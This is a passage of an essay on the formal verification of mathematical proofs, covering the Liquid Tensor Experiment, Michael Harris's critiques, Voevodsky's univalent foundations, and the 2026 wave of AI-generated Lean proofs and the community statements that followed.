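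They finished on 14 July 2022, during a workshop at the Institute for Computational and Experimental Research in Mathematics in Providence, as Commelin announced in *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022). Eighteen people, including Commelin and Topaz, took part in the formalization, and others gave technical help. The code ran to 90,967 lines, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments, and contained 2,360 definitions and just over 3,500 lemmas and theorems. The project took 19 months, 13 of them after Lean had checked the part that Scholze doubted.

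### Slips, a shortcut and an explanation

According to Scholze's report of June 2021, the proof was correct apart from the usual small imprecisions, though one had made him nervous. In the quotient of one space by another, each element has many representatives, and its norm is the infimum of theirs. The infimum need not be the norm of any representative, just as the numbers 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on have infimum 1 although none equals 1. The written proof had overlooked this. The repair was minor, but Scholze thought that an informal check would probably have missed the problem. A hypothesis in another lemma also needed correcting. Scholze had worried about exactly these kinds of mistake because the constants left little room for error.

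The formalizers also simplified the proof. The original used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. Commelin's team found that they could instead use an older and more explicit construction by Saunders Mac Lane. This required a lemma stating that if the Ext groups from Mac Lane's object to B all vanish, then the Ext groups from the original group A to B vanish too. The team knew of no publication containing the lemma. They had looked for a way around homotopy theory because it would be tedious to formalize, but the simpler argument is just as useful in a proof on paper.

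Scholze said he had also learned why the proof worked. When he issued the challenge, he didn't understand why he and Clausen had to leave the real numbers for the integer series, and he had asked whether anyone could avoid the detour. The formalization required Gordan's lemma, a standard fact about integer points in cones, so the team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry. This made Scholze realize that the detour turned a non-convex problem over the reals into a convex problem over the integers.

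Scholze had another reason to think Lean had helped people understand the proof. While looking for the proof, he couldn't keep all the objects in his head at once, and he expected readers to have the same trouble. Lean displayed the current goal at every stage, so Commelin could formalize the argument while seeing only a step or two ahead. When asked who now understood the proof besides its authors, Scholze said that the computer did, and so did Commelin.

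### Harris's column

Harris correctly predicted in an early instalment of Silicon Reckoner that people would come to see Scholze's challenge as a turning point. In *Mathematics and the Formal Turn* (2023), Avigad called the experiment a landmark. The cryptocurrency billionaire Charles Hoskinson cited Scholze and Buzzard when he explained why he was endowing a $20 million Lean-based centre at Carnegie Mellon. The centre later provided server support for the experiment.

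Harris had tried to offer a different interpretation before the challenge was met. Quanta Magazine had invited him to contribute columns, and he wrote one that started from Scholze's post on Xena. He says he had agreed to be quoted in an earlier Quanta article on automated reasoning only if it included his sentence about pure mathematics, understanding and the market, but the editors cut it before publication. He built the column around that sentence, to which Nuccio later objected. By Harris's account, Quanta rejected the column on "spurious and easily falsifiable grounds", and he suspects that it didn't fit the magazine's preferred story about technology. He started Silicon Reckoner sooner than he had planned, partly to publish a draft of the essay.

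The sentence about the market is a claim about what mathematicians want from a proof, so for Harris the interesting question is what they would gain if Lean accepted Scholze's proof. He had answered it in a January 2021 talk, less than eight weeks after the challenge, saying that automated proof checkers were unlikely to help with a proof's beauty, influence or contribution to understanding. He also quoted the geometer Michael Atiyah, who saw a proof as a check that he had understood, and not "the primary thing at all".

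Harris later found support in Scholze's remark about definitions, which Harris used in his reply to Mac. Silicon Reckoner quotes Scholze as adding that, after thinking about one concept for a long time, he needed another two or three years to write down the correct definition. Harris wondered how the people who took up the challenge felt about this. He sees the acceptance of a definition as a social process and thinks Scholze's definitions have transformed mathematics.

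Scholze and Bhargav Bhatt defined condensed sets, without using the name, in a 2013 paper. Scholze never tried to understand the definition thoroughly until Clausen arrived in Bonn in 2018 and convinced him that condensed sets were an improvement on topological spaces. A proof assistant could have checked the 2013 definition without giving anyone a reason to care about it. Quanta also focused on the definition in 2026, when *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* presented the replacement of topological spaces as the first step in a much larger program. In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, on Silicon Reckoner, Harris takes up a similar question from his Paris colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asked whether a computer could come up with the Poincaré conjecture rather than prove it.

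But the experiment also shows how much a definition can depend on a proof. Clausen and Scholze had already given up one definition of completeness for real vector spaces because the resulting theory didn't work. If the Ext groups hadn't vanished, they would have lost the definition of a liquid space as well, or at least their reason for choosing it. Scholze needed to know the theorem was true before he could say the definition was the right one, however creative it was.

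### Did formalization help anyone understand?

Scholze's report is direct evidence against Harris's prediction about proof checkers. Harris had listed understanding among the things they were unlikely to help with, and within months of the talk Scholze said that a formalization had taught him why his own proof worked.

Harris could fairly reply that Scholze noticed the convexity himself, rather than learning of it from Lean. He noticed it while talking to people who were formalizing a lemma, which is very close to the open-ended dialogue that Harris thinks a proof should start. Scholze took away a heuristic, which is what Harris says mathematicians want from rigorous proofs. But the conversation about Gordan's lemma took place only because Lean requires a proof of the lemma. A referee who knew the result would have had no reason to stop there.

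In the talk, Harris also worried that with machine checking, nobody except the author and the machine would need to understand a proof. But Commelin came to understand a proof that people had been avoiding because he was formalizing it. Commelin's 2023 talk *Liquid Tensor Experiment* is subtitled "A case study in epistemology of proof". So Harris underestimated how much formalizing a proof could help people understand it, at least when people do the formalizing. His worry is more serious when an AI system writes the formal proof, as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem, since nobody has to work through the argument.

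In December 2021 Massot, the blueprint's co-editor, was drafting a case for formalization. He told the Lean community (2021) that a sentence about fear in the draft was aimed at Harris, whose "non-sense ramblings" he didn't want to advertise. Scholze and Buzzard defended Harris on the same forum, and he thanked them.

### One theorem and ordinary proofs

Scholze chose a theorem that combined delicate estimates with abstract algebra, that hardly anyone had checked, and that he expected others to rely on without reading the proof. He also thought it was feasible to formalize, since most of the argument used undergraduate mathematics. A single theorem chosen for these reasons isn't typical, so verifying it can't show how often published proofs are wrong.

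Harris could even count the result in his favour. The most logically involved argument of Scholze's career turned out to be right after small repairs, which fits the claim that validity is almost always routine. The number theorist Andrew Granville has discussed flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the overall plan was robust, and this looks like another. But Scholze's proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture had also convinced experts, and it contained a mistake that nobody could repair with a minor change. Scholze couldn't tell which kind of proof he had this time, so it was reasonable to ask for a check.

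The experiment is much better evidence of what was possible. Scholze had written that success would be a strong signal that computers could now verify current research in very abstract mathematics, and one example is enough to establish that. One example is not enough to show that the effort would be worthwhile for an ordinary paper, whose author is unlikely to find 17 collaborators. Anyone can reuse some of the work, however, because the definitions of Ext that the project needed went into mathlib. The day after the proof was finished, Reid Barton, one of the formalizers, reminded the others that they still had to move the rest of the intended material into the library.

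## Whether formal proof will become the norm

While Scholze wanted a machine to check one theorem, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, hoped that machines would check the whole mathematical literature, including his own papers.

### Voevodsky's errors and his forecast

In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky described what had frightened him. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on a paper that was central to his theory of motives, which applies ideas from topology to algebraic equations. Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as he had stated it. Several groups had studied the paper since 1993 without noticing. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications.

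His other error took longer to confirm. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov. Simpson couldn't identify the wrong step in their proof, so other mathematicians didn't know whether the proof or the counterexample was mistaken. Voevodsky continued to believe the theorem until 2013. A proof assistant could have settled the question, if anyone had been willing to formalize both arguments, because at most one would have passed.

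Voevodsky also thought that mathematicians needed better foundations for this kind of checking. In set theory every number is a set, and there are several ways to build it. John von Neumann's 3 is the set {0, 1, 2}, while Ernst Zermelo's is {2}. So 1 is an element of von Neumann's 3 but not of Zermelo's, although the arithmetic is the same and nobody cares about the difference. Univalent foundations replace sets with types, which Voevodsky read as spaces. The objects of a type are points, and a proof that two objects are equal is a path between them. Under his univalence axiom, two types are equal whenever there is an equivalence between them, roughly a matching that works in both directions. Any theorem about one structure then holds for every equivalent structure, and nobody can state a property that the two versions of 3 don't share.

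According to Harris in Silicon Reckoner, Deligne said in a lecture that this reminded him of Newspeak, the language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that is meant to make heretical thoughts impossible to express. The comparison is accurate in one respect, since Voevodsky did want to make certain statements inexpressible. Harris takes it as a warning, because he thinks mathematics has always progressed by subverting its paradigms. But it is hard to see what anyone loses by being unable to ask whether 1 is an element of 3, and a mathematician who wants to ask can still use set theory. The restriction would be more worrying if journals accepted only one language.

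Harris heard Voevodsky predict in 2011 that within five years no serious journal would accept an article without a formal verification. By 2016 no leading journal had made such a rule, and Voevodsky died the following year. Most mathematicians who formalize have also settled on Lean, which is incompatible with his univalence axiom. There are two ways to match the type {yes, no} with the type {0, 1}, so univalence makes these types equal in two different ways. Lean treats any two proofs of the same equation as identical. If someone added univalence to Lean, the two matchings would have to coincide, and one could prove in Lean that 0 = 1.

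### Routine computations

The American Mathematical Society tells authors to leave out routine computations and just describe the procedure and state the result. In *Mathematics without Apologies*, Harris wrote that the society would have to reverse this advice under Voevodsky's plan, because a machine can't tell a routine computation from a clever trick and would need both written out.

Mike Shulman, a category theorist who works on homotopy type theory, the mathematics behind univalent foundations, had been discussing the book with Harris on Harris's blog. In *The Revolution Will Not Be Formalized*, Shulman (2015) complained that people confused homotopy type theory with computer formalization and might dislike one because of what they had heard about the other. Mathematicians have since formalized a great deal in Lean without univalence, which supports his point that the two are separate.

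In a comment under the post, Shulman quoted Harris's passage about routine computations and replied that "almost none of this is true". The machine has to check the computations, but the version for human readers can omit them. In a system called literate Agda, an author can write a single file and extract from it both the code for the computer and the article for people. Routine computations are also the easiest part of a proof to automate. Shulman thought mathematicians wouldn't adopt proof assistants widely until the programs could do this work for them.

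Another commenter added that mistakes are probably most likely in routine computations. Shulman's first thought was that such mistakes hardly matter, because everyone knows how the computation should come out, but he then acknowledged that outside category theory people sometimes compute things without knowing the answer in advance. An author who wrongly computes that an obstruction vanishes may go on to "prove" a false theorem. This is a good reason to have a machine check the parts that the society tells authors to leave out.

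Shulman was right about the labour, since no number theorist had to write out a routine computation when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. But he also assumed that authors would keep explaining their proofs to people, and said he had faith that mathematicians would manage this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that he published a four-page brief and no traditional written proof, because the AI-generated draft was 250,000 pages of "slop". Harris had worried about a different outcome, in which articles would fill up with details for the machine.

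Shulman predicted that universal checking would take "about 100 years, if it happens at all". He expected proof assistants to become more common, especially for long or complicated proofs, but in 2015 checking an ordinary proof took far more work than writing it, with little benefit. If enough authors began to do it anyway, journals might start to require it, as many already required the typesetting system TeX. He thought the change would feel gradual to the people living through it. His forecast depended on how much work people would have to do, which AI has since changed.

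### Who gives permission

In the title of a 2021 talk, Harris asked whether human beings should be "permitted" to practice mathematics unaccompanied, meaning without a mechanical seal of approval. He chose "permitted" because it implies that somebody has the power to refuse. Harris compared formal verification to LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians now use to write their papers. Skilled technical typists prepared manuscripts before word processing, but that profession has disappeared and authors now do the work themselves. As Harris tells it, publishers seem to have decided on this change, and the leaders of the mathematical community acquiesced.

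He could imagine the same thing happening with proofs. Once formalizing a paper is as easy as typing it in LaTeX, journals might require it and leave the painstaking part of refereeing to the machine. Daniel Grayson, who worked with Voevodsky on univalent foundations, had looked forward to referees being "relieved of the tedium" of checking proofs. Harris called this deskilling. He also mentioned the claim that software recognizes tumours better than radiologists do, so that a doctor who works without it could eventually be committing malpractice, and he asked whether any of this applied to mathematics.

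Shulman had used the TeX comparison to suggest that formal proof might become a requirement after most authors had already adopted it voluntarily. In 2022 Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner that a "formalization diktat" would be as irrelevant to the content of mathematics as the obligation to use LaTeX, though considerably more disruptive to the train of thought. This makes compulsion sound like a nuisance. The objection in his talk is much stronger. Mandatory checking would take a skill away from mathematicians, who often learn a proof properly only because they have agreed to referee it, whereas LaTeX took work away from typists.

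The formalizers' main answer is that they don't want to force anyone. Harris accepted that this was true of the Lean forum, except for Nuccio, who had found it "very nice" to imagine some authority enforcing compliance. Shulman answered the worry about deskilling by saying that referees could spend their time on whether a paper is interesting and well explained. They would also have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, which Lean's creator, de Moura, called "still going to be a human activity" at a 2026 symposium covered in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. Referees would therefore still need skill and judgment, but reading a statement and its definitions doesn't teach anyone how the proof works, and a referee who no longer has to read the proof may well skip it.

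### Hoskinson's gift

Harris fears that funders will decide whether formal proof becomes the norm before mathematicians do, and he cites Charles Hoskinson's $20 million center at Carnegie Mellon as an example. At the opening, Hoskinson predicted that thousands of mathematicians would grow up with its tools, that "a completely new language of mathematics" would evolve, and that more and more journals would follow the new paradigm. He also spoke of a "marketplace for deduction", since proving that software is correct is much the same problem as proving a theorem. Harris was delighted to find the speech because he no longer had to guess at Hoskinson's intentions.

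Harris explains what is wrong with this using a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice has internal goods, such as the understanding that a mathematician gets from a proof, and it needs external goods, such as money. A sudden supply of external goods can push mathematicians towards a paradigm that they wouldn't have chosen for mathematical reasons. Harris insinuated that Hoskinson was attempting a hostile takeover of part of mathematics, and later refused to apologize for the insinuation. He also doubted that the center would welcome criticism of its donor's vision. Harris knew of a colleague who shared his reservations about a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians but couldn't say so publicly because of a confidentiality agreement with a Silicon Valley company.

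Hoskinson's $20 million gift hasn't had the effect that he promised and Harris feared. The language that spread was Lean, which already existed, and mathlib's maintainers decide on the library's definitions. Larger sums have come from elsewhere. Avigad (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the US National Science Foundation launched an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics in autumn 2025, while the budgets of all its sister institutes were shrinking. Public money can also influence what people choose to work on. AI companies have spent far more than $20 million.

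Harris turned to these companies in June 2026, after the journalist Kevin Hartnett said on a podcast that a "massive exogenous force" was shaking mathematics. Harris objected in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that everyone knows what the force is. He expects it to keep shaking mathematics as long as doing so raises market valuations. In 2022 he had correctly predicted that money from the technology industry would change mathematics, but he had focused on the wrong donor.

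### A marginal concern?

In the same 2022 post, Harris told the Lean community that formalization was marginal for mathematicians and likely to remain so. But he said "all bets are off" if the technology industry injected enough money to alter the mathematical population.

In February 2026 Math, Inc.'s AI system Gauss and a group of mathematicians finished verifying the proofs that won Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem came in September, and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed within days. OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk had estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week.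 At that rate, one person would need more than three years to formalize the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof, even if it were as easy as a textbook.

OpenAI's models then proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The company published both versions on 26 October, along with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Formalizing a theorem in Lean was a research project in its own right when Scholze issued his challenge, but it now takes OpenAI about a day.

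Formalization can no longer reasonably be called marginal in mathematics, and mathematicians have noticed. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) recalls that he was about to write a post on AI when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized, and was about to try again when the Navier–Stokes news broke. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) points out that quite a few conjectures recently settled with AI have come with Lean proofs.

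It is still a reasonable description of what most mathematicians do. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of people in the profession have ever contributed to mathlib. Buzzard told the Stanford symposium that existing formal libraries have many gaps, and an author whose subject is not covered has to build the missing definitions before stating a theorem. The AI companies also have a reason to formalize that ordinary authors lack. Someone who doubts a number theorist's proof can ask its author about it, but when thousands of agents produce a proof that no person has read, a formal check is the quickest way to justify believing it.

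Such a check doesn't satisfy the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), who writes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that no human being had read the Navier–Stokes proof and its 616,000 lines of Lean in full. He distinguishes a certificate that a theorem is true from a demonstration that lets another person see why, and says OpenAI delivered only the certificate. Gamburd wants a compulsory standard of his own, under which nothing would count as mathematics until a human being had understood it and could explain it to someone else. Harris's view of proof as a social process lends some support to this standard, but such a strict rule would also be difficult to enforce, because mathematicians who need a correct theorem are unlikely to ignore it until somebody understands it.

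Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry took a milder position when they met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof should "supplement existing mathematical practice", with subject experts guiding the libraries. It says that authors should take responsibility for a paper's claims, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. It also recommends that departments give credit for formalization and for turning verified AI proofs into mathematics that people can read. The last recommendation implies that the group expects more proofs that are correct but unreadable. The group did not make formal proof a condition of publication, even though it met a decade after Voevodsky's deadline and had a working group on formalization.

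### The declaration Harris signed

Harris, Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 13 others had already made a similar statement in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They warn that AI can produce unreliable informal proofs, and also convincing but unreliable formalizations, because the translation between human and computer-encoded concepts can go wrong. They still ask authors who use AI to make reviewing easier, partly by "providing formal proofs where feasible and appropriate". They also suggest that professional organizations might insist on formal verification "when appropriate" for results obtained by automated techniques.

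The declaration is a lot for Harris to sign, given that he calls formalizing mathematical research almost always a waste of time. But 16 people wrote it, and Silicon Reckoner (2026) describes their relations to AI as extremely varied. The word "appropriate" also leaves each of them plenty of room for interpretation. The suggestion about insisting on verification applies only to results that machines helped to produce. Such a rule would leave Harris free to work without machines, and it would put the burden where Gamburd and others see the problem. If formal proof does become compulsory, it will probably be for machine-assisted results first.

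Avigad and Buzzard both gave supportive statements for the press release. Buzzard wrote that mathematicians should find it striking that technology companies are suddenly interested in their work. Harris and the leading formalizers are closer than they were in 2022, at least in their views on the influence of money.

The declaration also offers a reason for Harris's harsher tone about formalization itself. AI companies can generate problems, have a computer check the formal proofs and use the results as almost unlimited feedback for training. Companies sell some of the resulting models for warfare and mass surveillance. If formal libraries help train such models, it is harder for Harris to treat formalizing as other people's private pleasure, as he did in 2022. How much the libraries help is uncertain. In a later post on Silicon Reckoner, Harris quotes Timothy Chow's observation that mathlib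 is a tiny part of what language models learn from, and that they can usually produce correct proofs without using a proof assistant.

In that post, written after the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Harris also describes telling Thomas Hales that he might forbid anyone to formalize his own papers. Hales had a particular reason to object, because he had led the project that formally verified his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on so much computation that people couldn't check it all. Hales accused Harris of irresponsibility and said his example would lead to collapsing bridges and crashing airplanes. He later explained that he hadn't meant this literally, and cited software bugs that had caused or could have caused catastrophes. Harris replied that he fully understands why people verify software. Neither man showed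 how formalizing a number theory paper would make airplanes safer or lead to the autonomous weapons that Harris expects instead.

Harris gave his plainest answer on whether formalization should be compulsory in *Two modest proposals*, a satire published in Silicon Reckoner in June. He suggests appointing an AI avatar of Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1960s, as the official voice of mathematics. If asked whether mathematicians should have to submit their papers to autoformalization, the avatar would draw on the memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, where Grothendieck writes that fearing error and fearing truth are the same thing, and that a person afraid of being wrong can't discover anything. Harris concludes that the answer is "No; or so it appears."

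The passage is about the state of mind that leads to discovery, and a mathematician can work fearlessly and check the result afterward. Voevodsky's experience was also rather different. He says in his essay that he largely gave up curiosity-driven research because it was leading him to arguments so intricate that he could rely on nobody to catch his mistakes. He wanted a proof assistant so that he could continue that research.
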